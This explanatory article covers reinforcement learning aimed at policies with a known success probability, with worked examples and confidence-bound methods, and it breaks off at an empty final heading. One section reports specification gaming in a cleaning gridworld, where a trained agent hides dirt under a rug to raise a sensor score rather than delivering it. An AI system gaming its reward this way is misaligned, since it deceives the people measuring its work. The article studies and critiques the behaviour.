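# Reinforcement learning for policies whose reliability is known

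## What it means to know how reliably a policy performs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent tries an action, observes what follows and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have used the method for board games, video games, robots, recommendation systems and financial trading, and they usually look for the behaviour with the highest average total reward. That may be enough for a game, but people who use a robot in a hospital also want to know, preferably before it starts its round, how often it will finish.

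Reinforcement learning can serve this other aim too: to train a behaviour and deliver it with a justified statement of how often it succeeds.

### States, actions and runs

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on where the agent is now, not on how it got there (Mason, 2018, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies*).

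A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action from what the agent observes. One complete run of a policy is a rollout, and the total reward collected in it is the return. Some versions discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (below 1) for every step that has passed. Since chance enters at each step, the same policy produces different rollouts with different returns. The usual objective is therefore the expected return, which Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, define for a policy π as

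J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over all the rollouts that π might produce.

A success criterion is a yes-or-no test on a run, and a policy's success probability is the chance that one run passes it. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that this probability is also an expected value, because it equals the average score when a run scores 1 if it ever reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't.

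A learner that is given all the probabilities in the MDP can calculate the best policy. Reinforcement learning is for the case where the learner has only sampling access, meaning that it can try actions and see what follows but isn't told the probabilities or its own success rate.

### A delivery in three legs

Suppose a robot carries parcels across an industrial site in three legs, with three possible routes on each. The shortcut, S, takes 1 minute, and the robot breaks down on it 5% of the time. The main road, R, takes 3 minutes, with a 0.5% risk of a breakdown. Crossing the yard, C, takes 1 minute, with a 0.1% risk, but the site's owner has forbidden it. The reward is 10 if the robot arrives, minus 1 for every planned minute, and all the planned minutes count even if the robot breaks down on the first leg. A run succeeds if the robot arrives within 8 minutes.

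A breakdown ends the run, so a policy here can be written as three letters, one for each step. There are 27 combinations, eight of them without C, and the order of the letters doesn't affect the figures. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its steps; *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general formula. For RRS, the robot arrives with probability 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.95 = 0.941, and the expected return is ten times that, less 7 minutes.

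| Policy | Planned minutes | Expected return | Arrival probability | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 3 | 6.97 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| SSS | 3 | 5.57 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| RSS | 5 | 3.98 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| RRS | 7 | 2.41 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| RRR | 9 | 0.85 | 0.985 | 0 |

CCC scores best on both return and success because neither the reward nor the success criterion accounts for the yard being off limits. The ban has to be added as a constraint, a limit that the policy must respect whatever its reward.

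When the yard is closed, SSS, RSS and RRS rank in opposite orders by return and by success. Replacing one S with an R raises the arrival probability by about four percentage points, which adds about 0.4 to the expected reward, but it also adds two minutes, which subtract 2. RRR is too cautious, because it arrives more often than any other permitted policy but always a minute late.

### Good, near-best, reliable, known

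High expected return is what training ordinarily pursues. SSS has the most of any permitted policy and loses about one parcel in seven.

Near-optimality compares a policy with the best one available. Theorists usually state it as a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) defines an algorithm as (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a policy whose expected return is within ε of the optimum after a specified number of episodes. Steier recommends such guarantees where a good long-run average isn't enough, as in a clinical trial that can't keep assigning a harmful treatment while the algorithm converges.

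But the best available policy may be poor. If a flood raised the breakdown risk on every route to 50%, SSS would be exactly optimal among the permitted policies, yet it would deliver only one parcel in eight. Requiring near-optimality can also exclude reliable policies where they exist. In the original example, RRS is the most dependable permitted policy, but its return is 3.17 below that of SSS, so requiring a return within 1 of the optimum rules it out. If the reward were changed to 1 for success and 0 for anything else, a near-optimal policy would have close to the highest attainable success probability, but its reliability would remain unknown until that highest probability was found.

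In automated planning, which computes policies from a model, high success probability is an objective in its own right. In *Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet study two versions of the problem. MaxProb is to find the greatest probability of reaching the goal and a policy that attains it, while AtLeastProb is to find any policy that meets a given threshold. Unlike a planner, a robot that learns from trials isn't given the MDP, so its policy may have a success probability of 0.941 without anyone knowing.

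Knowing a policy's success probability means having good evidence for a figure. Ten clean deliveries in a row are weak evidence, since SSS produces them about 21% of the time. The training process may not provide much evidence either. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) observes that existing algorithms give users little information about the current policy before running it, and that performance can drop sharply during learning when the agent starts to explore unfamiliar states. It proposes that before each episode an algorithm should output a return certificate, which is a confidence interval for the policy's expected return, and an optimality certificate, which bounds how far the policy may fall short of the best one.

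Someone who wants to know a success rate needs the return certificate. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the lower end of the interval is a lower bound on the success probability. Dann and colleagues stress that their certificates cover the expected sum of rewards and can't predict the outcome of a single episode. If the reward combines arrivals and minutes into one total, as the parcel robot's does, even the exact expected return would not determine the failure rate.

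Knowing how often a policy succeeds is useful even when the policy is unreliable. An operator who knows that a robot succeeds 70% of the time can keep it off urgent jobs, or send two such robots, at least one of which will succeed 91% of the time if their failures are independent. Without evidence of the success rate, the operator would have no basis for either decision, even if the robot in fact succeeded 94% of the time.

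### The aim in exact terms

The aim can now be stated. Start from a description of the environment, a success criterion, a required success probability p and a confidence level 1 − δ. A training procedure must return a policy π that succeeds with probability at least p, or return nothing, and it may get this wrong only rarely:

Pr( the procedure returns a policy whose success probability is below p ) ≤ δ.

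The user may fix p beforehand, or the procedure may report the highest p that its evidence supports. The procedure needs the option of returning no policy because there may be none that reaches the required p. For example, no policy for the parcel robot reaches 0.95 when the yard is closed.

The statement contains two probabilities. The first, p, concerns future runs of the policy. With p = 0.9, at least nine deliveries in ten succeed in the long run. The second, 1 − δ, concerns the data behind the claim. With δ = 0.05, an unlucky batch of trial runs leads the procedure to release a substandard policy at most 5% of the time. Collecting more data can lower δ for the same policy and the same p, but it doesn't make the robot break down less often.

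A bound can be based on trial runs or on a mathematical proof about a model of the environment. A bound based on a proof need not include a δ, but it is still uncertain whether the model matches the real environment.

A policy's success probability p depends on the environment, so the figure has no meaning without a description of that environment. Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor in which an agent has to survive five steps, each with the same chance q of a slip that ends the run. The best policy is always to move right, and it succeeds with probability (1 − q)⁵, which is 0.951 when q is 1% and 0.774 when q is 5%. They therefore treat the corridor itself as a random draw, and certify the probability that the policy will reach a chosen performance level in the next corridor. Using 250 sampled corridors and 1,000 rollouts in each, at 99% confidence, they obtained bounds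 close to the true values, which can be computed in such a small example. Their method takes the policy as given, however it was trained. The aim stated above also requires the procedure to find the policy.

Reward still matters for choosing among policies that are reliable enough. If the parcel robot's owner asks for p = 0.85, then SSS, RSS and RRS all qualify, and the owner can choose SSS because it has the highest return. At p = 0.9, only RRS and its reorderings qualify.

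### Assured reinforcement learning

*Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) gives an early numerical version of the aim. In its main example, a robot collects flags in a building where cameras watch some of the doorways, and detection ends the mission. The owners require that the robot reach the goal with probability at least 0.75 and bring more than two flags on average. Mason and colleagues note that including these requirements in the reward doesn't work, because a learner maximises its reward and doesn't keep a quantity within a specified range.

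In their method, an engineer first uses partial knowledge of the building to write a coarse MDP in which each room is one location, which cuts 14,976 states to 448. A model checker, a program that examines every state of a model and computes exact probabilities, then tests candidate policies for this coarse model. Of 10,000 random candidates, 14 met both requirements. The user picks one of these policies, and the robot learns the details by ordinary reinforcement learning, using only actions that are consistent with it. If the policy avoids room A, the robot can't enter room A even to explore.

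Ordinary learning without a plan reached an expected reward of 4.01 and a goal probability of 0.72, just under the owners' requirement. Learning with the most cautious of three selected plans met the requirement with a goal probability of 0.9, but its expected reward was lower, at 2.85. Another plan improved on ordinary learning in both measures, with an expected reward of 4.5 and a goal probability of 0.78. Ordinary learning hadn't found the best policy even after more than a billion episodes, so part of the gap came from poor search rather than a conflict between reward and reliability.

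The robot's owner knows the 0.9 from a model checker, whose result is exact for the coarse model. But that model assumes the robot crosses each guarded doorway at the spot the camera sees least. At one doorway, the risk of detection is 0.06 at that spot and 0.18 in full view. The robot has to learn where to cross, and Mason and colleagues warn that its policy may violate the requirements if it hasn't learned enough. They ran each final policy 10,000 times, and the results are the evidence that the robot did learn this. Mason later added a procedure for correcting the coarse model when a learned policy misses its targets. The method still needs some prior knowledge, and when a search finds no acceptable plan, the user can't tell whether none exists or the search stopped too early.

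### Wen's objection to surrogate rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, Wen (2019) wrote that the aim is to "learn policies that are known to have reliable task performance." Wen objects that algorithms optimise reward-based surrogates for the task instead of performance at the task itself. This practice assumes that a policy with higher expected reward performs the task better, which is trivially true in a game where the goal is to maximise the score, but rarely true when an engineer has to invent the reward.

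Wen attributes the problem to a mismatch between how people design rewards and how they use them. A designer is usually satisfied if some optimal policy for the reward performs the task in the training environment. The user needs every optimal policy to perform it, possibly in a different environment, because the algorithm may return any of them. In the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, whether or not it performs the task.

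For simple tasks, the reward can be made to match the goal. Wen's example is a robot hand that must touch an object within ten time steps. If the reward is 1 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise, maximising the expected total reward is the same as maximising the success probability. The parcel robot would likewise settle on RRS under such a reward if the yard were closed to it. But learning is slow, because the agent may act for a long time before it receives any reward. Wen also doubts that training will find the optimum, since details such as the network's structure or the random seed can drastically change the result. This last problem seems the hardest to solve, because even with a reward that matches the task perfectly, the user is left with a policy whose quality hasn't been measured.

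Wen responds by giving the learner more information about the task than a reward can express. Constraints limit which policies training may return. Specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what happens and when, show how a task breaks into stages and what the agent has to remember between them. Expert demonstrations provide examples of the wanted behaviour, and a learner can also try to infer the expert's preferences from them.

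## Why maximising reward does not by itself give known reliability

Wen's complaint is about rewards that stand in for a task. A poor stand-in is only one way that maximising reward can leave a user with an unreliable policy, or with a reliable one and no way of knowing it. Other problems come from averaging and from the limits of what a reward can express, and some remain even when the reward is exactly right.

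### An average can hide failures

Suppose a driver has 30 minutes to reach a station. The motorway takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 80 minutes on the tenth, so it averages 26. The back road always takes 28. A learner that minimises average travel time picks the motorway, so the driver misses one train in ten, even though the back road would always get them there on time.

Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, replaces the average with the probability that this driver cares about. The user chooses a threshold ρ for the return G, and training looks for the policy π that maximises

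P( G ≥ ρ ).

For the driver, the condition is arriving within a time budget. Operations researchers call this problem Stochastic On-Time Arrival and have long solved it by calculation when they know how travel times vary.

A standard algorithm can't maximise this probability directly, because the best action depends on what has already happened. The driver should take the back road with 30 minutes left but the motorway with 25, when the back road is certain to be late and the motorway still gets the driver there on time nine times in ten. Farhi therefore includes the return still needed in the state. An agent in state s that needs ρ more is in the augmented state (s, ρ), and earning r takes it to (s′, ρ − r). If the original rewards are never negative, the new reward is 1 when the amount still needed reaches zero, and 0 before that. The expected total of this reward is the probability of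 reaching the threshold, so existing algorithms can maximise it without modification.

For routing, let vᵢ(t) be the highest possible probability of reaching the destination from junction i with t minutes left. It satisfies

vᵢ(t) = maxⱼ ∫₀ᵗ pᵢⱼ(w) vⱼ(t − w) dw,

where pᵢⱼ(w) is the probability density of taking w minutes from i to j. For each neighbouring junction j, the formula averages the chance of success from there over all the travel times that leave some budget, and the driver picks the junction with the highest average.

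Farhi tested the method on a five-by-five grid of junctions with random travel times, using Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state. From the middle of the grid, the learned policy moves down when less than about 17 units of time remain and moves right when more remain. A version with a neural network handled grids of up to 60 by 60 junctions, and training on the largest took sixteen and a half hours.

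Farhi reports that raising the time budget from 80 to 90 lifts the arrival probability from 0.36 to 0.84, and calls this trade-off the price of reliability. Farhi attributes these figures to a trip across the five-by-five grid, but the largest budget there was 30, and an appendix reports near-certain arrival at budgets of 23 or more. The figures are therefore better read as an illustration of the trade-off than as a measurement. The learned values are also not exact arrival probabilities, because the learning rule multiplies by 0.99 at every move. A trip from corner to corner takes at least eight moves, so even a certain arrival would have a value of at most 0.99⁸, or 0.92. Farhi doesn't compare the new policy with one trained on average travel time, so the experiments don't show how many late arrivals the method prevents.

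The change of objective is still the right one for the driver, even though the best available policy may be a poor one.

### Tasks that no reward can express

The driver's problem needed a larger state before a reward could express it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of limit in general. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Much of reinforcement learning rests on the "reward hypothesis" that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a reward.

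Abel and colleagues let the designer state a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. For each type, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures.

One of their examples has only two states and two actions. The task is to use a different action in each state, in either arrangement. A simple version, in which the agent always passes through state A and then state B, shows why no reward works. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for the two actions in A, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for the same actions in B. The acceptable policies earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁, and the unacceptable ones earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

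A more natural case is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the rest.

These cases aren't all contrived. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

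This probably matters less for reliability than it first appears to, because a designer can often enlarge the state. If the grid robot's state included its first move, a reward could penalise any later change of direction. A required success probability is also easy to express once the state includes everything needed to judge success. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, every policy that succeeds at least 90% of the time scores higher than every policy that doesn't.

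This makes the state space larger, and a designer has to notice that something is missing. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs the full transition probabilities, which a learner that can only sample transitions doesn't have. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

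### When the reward is a faulty proxy

More often, a suitable reward exists but the designer writes a different one. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns a high reward by exploiting a difference between the reward and what the designer wanted. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) points out that many researchers never have to write a reward, since they test their algorithms on benchmarks that come with one. In applied projects, success can depend on how the reward is written, and Roy concludes that this problem has no universal solution.

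*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) measures the effect in a small environment. A cleaning robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry patches to the bin one at a time, or it can put a rug over the dirt. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, up to 24. The real objective is the number of patches that reach the bin.

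Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that always covered the dirt scored 24 on the sensor every time and delivered no patches. On average, an honest policy scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches. The sensor barely distinguishes the two policies, and the one that delivered nothing scored slightly higher.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the values. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's score, the network's policy scored 23, covered two patches and delivered none.

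A second agent trained for 800 episodes with a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt in hand. This use of constrained optimisation changed the behaviour considerably. The sensor score was again 23, but the agent covered nothing and delivered two patches of the four. Osei describes the final policy as free of both concealment and abandonment. The study's own accounting contradicts half of this, because it records a cost of 1 for the constrained agent, and without any covering that cost can only come from a patch that the agent picked up and never delivered. (The figures for the first agent don't quite agree either. A sensor score of 23 means that three patches had disappeared from view, while the accounting lists two.)

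The accounting rests on an identity that holds for every episode in this environment:

sensor gain = patches delivered + cost.

Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip, and the cost counts the patches under rugs and in the grip. If a hard limit kept the cost at or below K, deliveries to the bin could fall short of the sensor gain by at most K. Osei proves this but trains with a penalty instead of a hard limit, so nobody has yet tested the bound on a trained agent.

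The identity also weakens Osei's claim that the agent never sees the real objective during training, because anyone who can measure the cost can subtract it from the sensor gain and obtain the number of deliveries. The designer knew both tricks in advance and could detect them perfectly, and so could have written the correct reward. The agent also learned from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote those recordings and the agent went back to performing like the first agent, so the penalty doesn't seem to have been enough by itself. The study is good evidence that the hacking can happen, but its evidence for the remedy is weaker because it used one fixed layout and reports no repeated training runs.

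### The same reward can produce very different policies

Even if the reward is right in every respect, which policy training returns depends partly on chance. The network starts from random weights, and the agent explores at random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices for a given training run.

The reward alone doesn't determine how reliable a trained policy is. In *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, Yang (2026) trained several standard algorithms, with ten seeds each, on the default reward of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must come to rest on a landing pad. Without wind, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, landed successfully in 98.8% of episodes on average. DQN averaged 57.2%, with a standard deviation of 30.5 percentage points between seeds, and discrete soft actor-critic never learned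 to land.

When Yang added wind, PPO's average fell to 81.2%, with a standard deviation of 26.3 points. Two of the ten seeds never reached 90% during training. The average describes the training procedure, but a user receives a single policy. Eight policies that land 95% of the time and two that land 26% of the time would also average 81.2%, although none of them would succeed at close to that rate.

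The optimiser may also stop short of the best policy, as it did in the flag-collecting example after more than a billion episodes. The final score doesn't show whether this has happened. A success rate of 80% may be the most the environment allows, or training may have settled on a mediocre policy when a much better one was available.

### Paying only for success

Reward maximisation can solve part of this problem by using the reward from Wen's robot-hand example, which is 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other. Expected return then equals success probability, and unusually good runs can no longer offset failures, because no run earns more than 1. With this reward, the driver with 30 minutes would take the back road. Farhi's method combines the same reward with a state that tracks the remaining budget.

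However, the reward must not be discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a success after 100 steps counts for 0.37. A policy that always succeeds in 100 steps would therefore score lower than one that succeeds 60% of the time in 10 steps, which scores 0.54.

Without discounting, this reward removes the difference between average return and success probability, but learning is slow, as Wen warned. If random exploration succeeds in one of every 10,000 runs on average, there is a 37% chance that the first 10,000 runs all fail, and until one succeeds the agent can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Even on the five-by-five road grid, Farhi's estimates began to settle only after 40 to 60 million episodes.

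Designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, which may bring back the faulty proxy. Potential-based shaping is a safe way to add them because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number φ(s), such as minus the distance to the next target, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Osei used it to guide the cleaning robot towards dirt and the bin, but still needed recordings of honest cleaning before the agent delivered anything reliably.

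The success test can also be wrong. Suppose the test counts a run of the cleaning robot as a success if the sensor reads 24 at the end. The policy that hides all the dirt passes on all 20 of Osei's layouts, while the honest policy sometimes fails. Training on this test would favour the policy that hides the dirt, and careful measurement with the same test would then rate it as perfectly reliable.

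After training, the user still doesn't know the policy's success probability. The returns seen during training come from a policy that keeps changing and sometimes explores at random. A trained network's values are estimates, and an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. Farhi's method attaches no confidence level to its probabilities, although the paper's title refers to a "guaranteed return".

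### Aiming for a level instead of a maximum

A user who needs 90% reliability may not need an agent that maximises anything. The research project SatisfIA studies AI agents that aim for a stated level of an objective, called an aspiration, instead of maximising it. Its researchers doubt that anyone can write an objective function that is safe for a very capable agent to maximise. In their simplest design, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given value.

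The agent first uses a model of the world to compute the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. If the aspiration lies between them, some policy meets it exactly. In one of the project's examples, a household robot that buys apples can walk to the market, where it buys either three apples or six, take a bus that gets there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. Its possible expected totals run from 0 to 6.

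Suppose the aspiration is an average of 2.5 apples. The robot could walk to the market and buy three apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. It could also always take the bus, which gets it to the market with probability 2/3, and there buy six apples with probability 1/4 and three with probability 3/4. It would then buy 3.75 apples on average when it reaches the market, and 2.5 overall. Usually many policies meet an aspiration, while only one, or a few equivalent ones, reach a maximum. SatisfIA proposes using this freedom to choose policies that are safer in other respects, such as those that change the environment less.

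The aim of known reliability has the same form, because it asks for a success probability of at least p. But an exact aspiration fits this aim poorly. If a robot could deliver 99% of its parcels, an aspiration of exactly 0.9 would make it fail on purpose. The researchers can avoid this by using an interval, such as 0.9 to 1. However, they are wary of targets without an upper limit because a maximising agent would also satisfy them, and such an agent would also satisfy an interval that runs up to 1.

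An expected total is still an average. The project's researchers warn that an agent that must restore the global mean temperature could meet the target by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. They therefore add criteria that favour moderate actions and less variable totals, rather than relying on the aspiration alone.

Aiming for a set level of reward doesn't fix a faulty measure either. A cleaning robot that aims for a sensor score of 22 can cover two patches and stop. It has less incentive than a maximiser to look for extreme exploits, which is an advantage, but the ordinary exploit in Osei's environment takes a single action.

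The guarantee that the expected total will match the aspiration holds only if the world model is correct. The project assumes a sufficiently good model at the outset and calls for a decision rule written by hand instead of one that emerges from training. That makes the rule easier to analyse, but it excludes the usual arrangement in which a single trained network is the policy. For a learner with sampling access, the hard part is finding out whether the model is good enough, and setting an aspiration doesn't help with that.

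### Training without a task reward

Yang proposes Prescriptive Policy Learning, a method that uses no task reward. Yang argues that designers who use a reward compress what they know about good behaviour into a single number, which agents then have to decode from long and noisy runs. In the new method, designers instead write down principles, such as staying upright and slowing down near the ground.

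Each principle consists of a key quantity q, such as the lander's vertical speed, and a reference value q̃ for the current state. The score of an action is the amount by which it reduces the squared distance to the reference:

δ = E[ ½(q̃ − q)² − ½(q̃ − q′)² ],

where q′ is the quantity after the action. If the lander is descending at 3 metres per second, the reference is 1 and an action slows it to 2, the score is ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score is still a number that the agent receives at every step, so the method resembles reward learning with no concern for later steps. Planning ahead is the job of the references, which the designer has to supply.

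On Lunar Lander with wind, the method succeeded in 84.6% of episodes and PPO in 81.2%, a small difference next to PPO's standard deviation of 26.3 points between seeds. The new method's standard deviation was only 3.0 points, which is more impressive than its higher average. It also took a median of about 29,000 steps to first reach 90%, compared with 790,000 for PPO. Someone who can train only once would have good reason to prefer the new method.

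The comparison isn't quite even, because Yang's method uses references that an engineer worked out from the lander's dynamics, while its competitors use a general-purpose reward. None of those competitors trained on a plain reward for success. On a simulated robot arm under gravity, Yang's method reached its target in 99.3% of episodes and soft actor-critic in 37.9%, but the arm's default reward penalises the torque needed to hold it up. Some of that gap may therefore come from a poor reward rather than from the use of rewards in general.

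Principles can be imperfect proxies too. Staying upright and descending gently are useful, but a lander can do both without landing. About half of the method's failures in wind were episodes that ran out of time before the lander touched the ground.

The method also doesn't establish how reliable any one policy is. Yang suggests that principles could make safety guarantees easier to provide, but doesn't provide one. The 84.6% is an average over ten policies, each tested on the same 200 episodes, and Yang gives no confidence bound for any of them. The figure also applies only to that wind. Policies trained in still air landed almost every time in those conditions, but succeeded in 72.5% of episodes when Yang turned the wind on.

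## Measuring a success rate from trial runs

Yang's success rates come from counting landings. Such a count can support a confidence bound if the policy stays frozen, the outcome of one run doesn't influence another, and all the runs come from the same environment. Each run is then like a toss of the same biased coin, with the policy's success probability as the chance of heads. The calculation uses only the number of runs and the number of successes, so a huge neural network needs no more runs than the parcel robot's three-letter policies.

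### Runs without a failure

Suppose a user requires a success probability of p and will release the policy only if it succeeds in all of n runs. A policy whose true success probability is below p passes this test with a probability of less than pⁿ. The user therefore needs pⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln p, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln p.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the user needs 29 runs without a failure for p = 0.9, 299 for p = 0.99 and 2,995 for p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, the number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the tolerated failure rate, so each additional nine in p requires about ten times as many runs. A robot that makes one delivery an hour, day and night, would need about four months to complete 2,995 runs.

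This rule protects the user from bad policies, but it also rejects many good ones. If the parcel robot's owner asks for p = 0.9, SSS, which falls short of that, passes the 29-run test only 1.2% of the time. RRS meets the requirement, with a success rate of 94%, but passes only 17% of the time. With more runs, the owner can allow some failures at the same confidence, such as one in 46 runs or two in 61. In 600 runs the owner could allow 47 failures, and RRS would then pass about 98% of the time. The owner has to choose one of these tests before the trials begin.

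### Runs with some failures

Instead of setting a pass mark, the user can run the policy a fixed number of times and calculate a lower bound from the result. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

lower bound = observed rate − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

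If a policy succeeds in 570 of 600 runs, the observed rate is 0.95 and the deduction at 95% confidence is 0.05, which leaves a lower bound of 0.900. Halving the deduction would take four times as many runs.

Hoeffding's bound has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1, so it allows for more variation than a policy that nearly always succeeds can produce. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes. After s successes in n runs, it is the value L at which a policy with success probability L would achieve s or more successes with probability exactly δ:

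Σᵢ₌ₛⁿ C(n, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs succeed. For 570 successes in 600 runs, L is about 0.93. If every run succeeds, only one term of the sum remains and the equation becomes Lⁿ = δ, which is the no-failure rule again. After 29 clean runs the exact bound is 0.90, while Hoeffding's is only 0.77.

The 95% confidence doesn't cover someone who tests many policies and reports only the best result.

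Successes come in whole numbers, which makes the Clopper–Pearson bound a little more cautious than its confidence level requires. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) removes this extra caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The new bound is never below the Clopper–Pearson bound and holds with exactly the stated confidence. The paper checks this on five simulated robot tasks, with 100 bounds per task and 40 runs per bound. Between 90 and 97 of the bounds held on each task, and the expected number was 95.

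Because the bound depends on a random number, two people with the same data will report different bounds. At 95% confidence, a policy that hasn't yet failed also gets a lower bound of exactly 1 one time in twenty, even after a single run. This is within the 5% error that the method permits, but it would be strange to certify that a policy never fails on that basis.

For scores other than success and failure, Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of results. A slightly looser version, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, subtracts the same amount as Hoeffding's bound but holds for every threshold at once. The driver in the station example could record 600 trips, take the share that finished within any chosen time, and subtract 0.05 to get a valid lower bound on the probability of arriving within that time. The driver wouldn't have to choose the time in advance.

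Many published success rates rest on far fewer runs. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to generate robot policies, gives 95% Wilson intervals for sets of ten trials. Ten successes out of ten give an interval from 0.72 to 1. Wilson's formula is an approximation and is slightly optimistic here, since the exact lower end is 0.69. Each trial is a separate attempt to generate and train a policy, so the interval describes the reliability of the whole pipeline, not how often any one of the resulting policies succeeds.

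### One policy, many tasks

A policy often has to work in places where nobody has tested it, and repeated runs in a few places can then give a very misleading bound. Suppose a robot always succeeds at 90% of sites and always fails at the rest. An engineer who tests it 100 times at each of five random sites has a 59% chance of picking only sites where it succeeds. The resulting 500 successes would give a lower bound of 0.994, although the true success rate across sites is 0.9. The bound should be wrong at most 5% of the time, but here it is wrong 59% of the time, because runs at the same site aren't independent evidence about other sites.

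One remedy is to visit a new random site for every run. The exact bound then applies directly to the next run at the next site. But this makes each run expensive, and Schnitzer and colleagues argue that a warehouse operator, who will use the robot in one warehouse for a long time, would instead want to know whether its long-run success rate there will be acceptable.

Their method has two stages. The user draws n tasks at random from the population of tasks, which can have any distribution, and chooses a required performance level B. For each sampled task, the user runs the policy repeatedly and calculates a lower bound on its performance on that task. Each bound may be wrong with probability at most β. If the criterion is yes-or-no, the Clopper–Pearson bound is used. The user then counts the tasks whose lower bound is below B and calls this number k.

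The second stage extends the result to the next task. Let S(B) be the probability that a new task is one on which the policy's true performance is at least B. The theorem states that

Pr( S(B) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε is the solution of

Pr( Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K ) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Pr( Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K ).

Bin(a, b) is the number of successes in a independent trials that each succeed with probability b. The first term is the probability that at least K of the n − k passing bounds are correct. The right-hand side is the probability of drawing at most n − K bad tasks if a fraction ε of the population is bad. Because δ is divided by n + 1, the user can try every K after seeing the data and keep the one that gives the smallest ε.

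K allows for a few wrong bounds, which a large collection will probably contain. If 250 tasks all pass, with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is about 2.5%, which exceeds the 1% that δ permits. Setting K to 248 tolerates two wrong bounds, and the equation then gives an ε of about 0.059. The user can state with 99% confidence that the policy reaches level B on at least 94% of tasks. If the performance on each sampled task were known exactly, 250 passes would support a figure of 98%, by the no-failure rule.

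Schnitzer and colleagues applied the theorem to the 250 sampled corridors from the first section. The certified share of corridors was slightly below the true share at every level B.

They then applied the method to larger problems. In a grid world, a policy had to cross one of two slippery bridges, and the longer but safer route correctly received the better certificate. Two other benchmarks, Cheetah and Walker, used simulated running bodies whose mass and size varied from task to task. For these, the method certified return instead of success. In the last benchmark, Zones, a robot had to reach some coloured areas and avoid others in a given order. Between 50 and 200 tasks, with 100 to 1,000 runs on each, were enough for informative certificates. Schnitzer and colleagues checked the certified values against 10 million runs per environment and found them sound in every case. They repeated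 each test only ten times and plotted the averages, so the comparison supports the theorem but couldn't by itself distinguish a 1% error rate from a 5% one.

The number of runs needed doesn't grow with the number of states, and the new certificates hardly changed on a larger version of the bridge grid. An earlier method from the same group, which first learns a model of the transition probabilities, gave much weaker guarantees on the larger grid than on the original.

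### Tests for robots that allow early stopping

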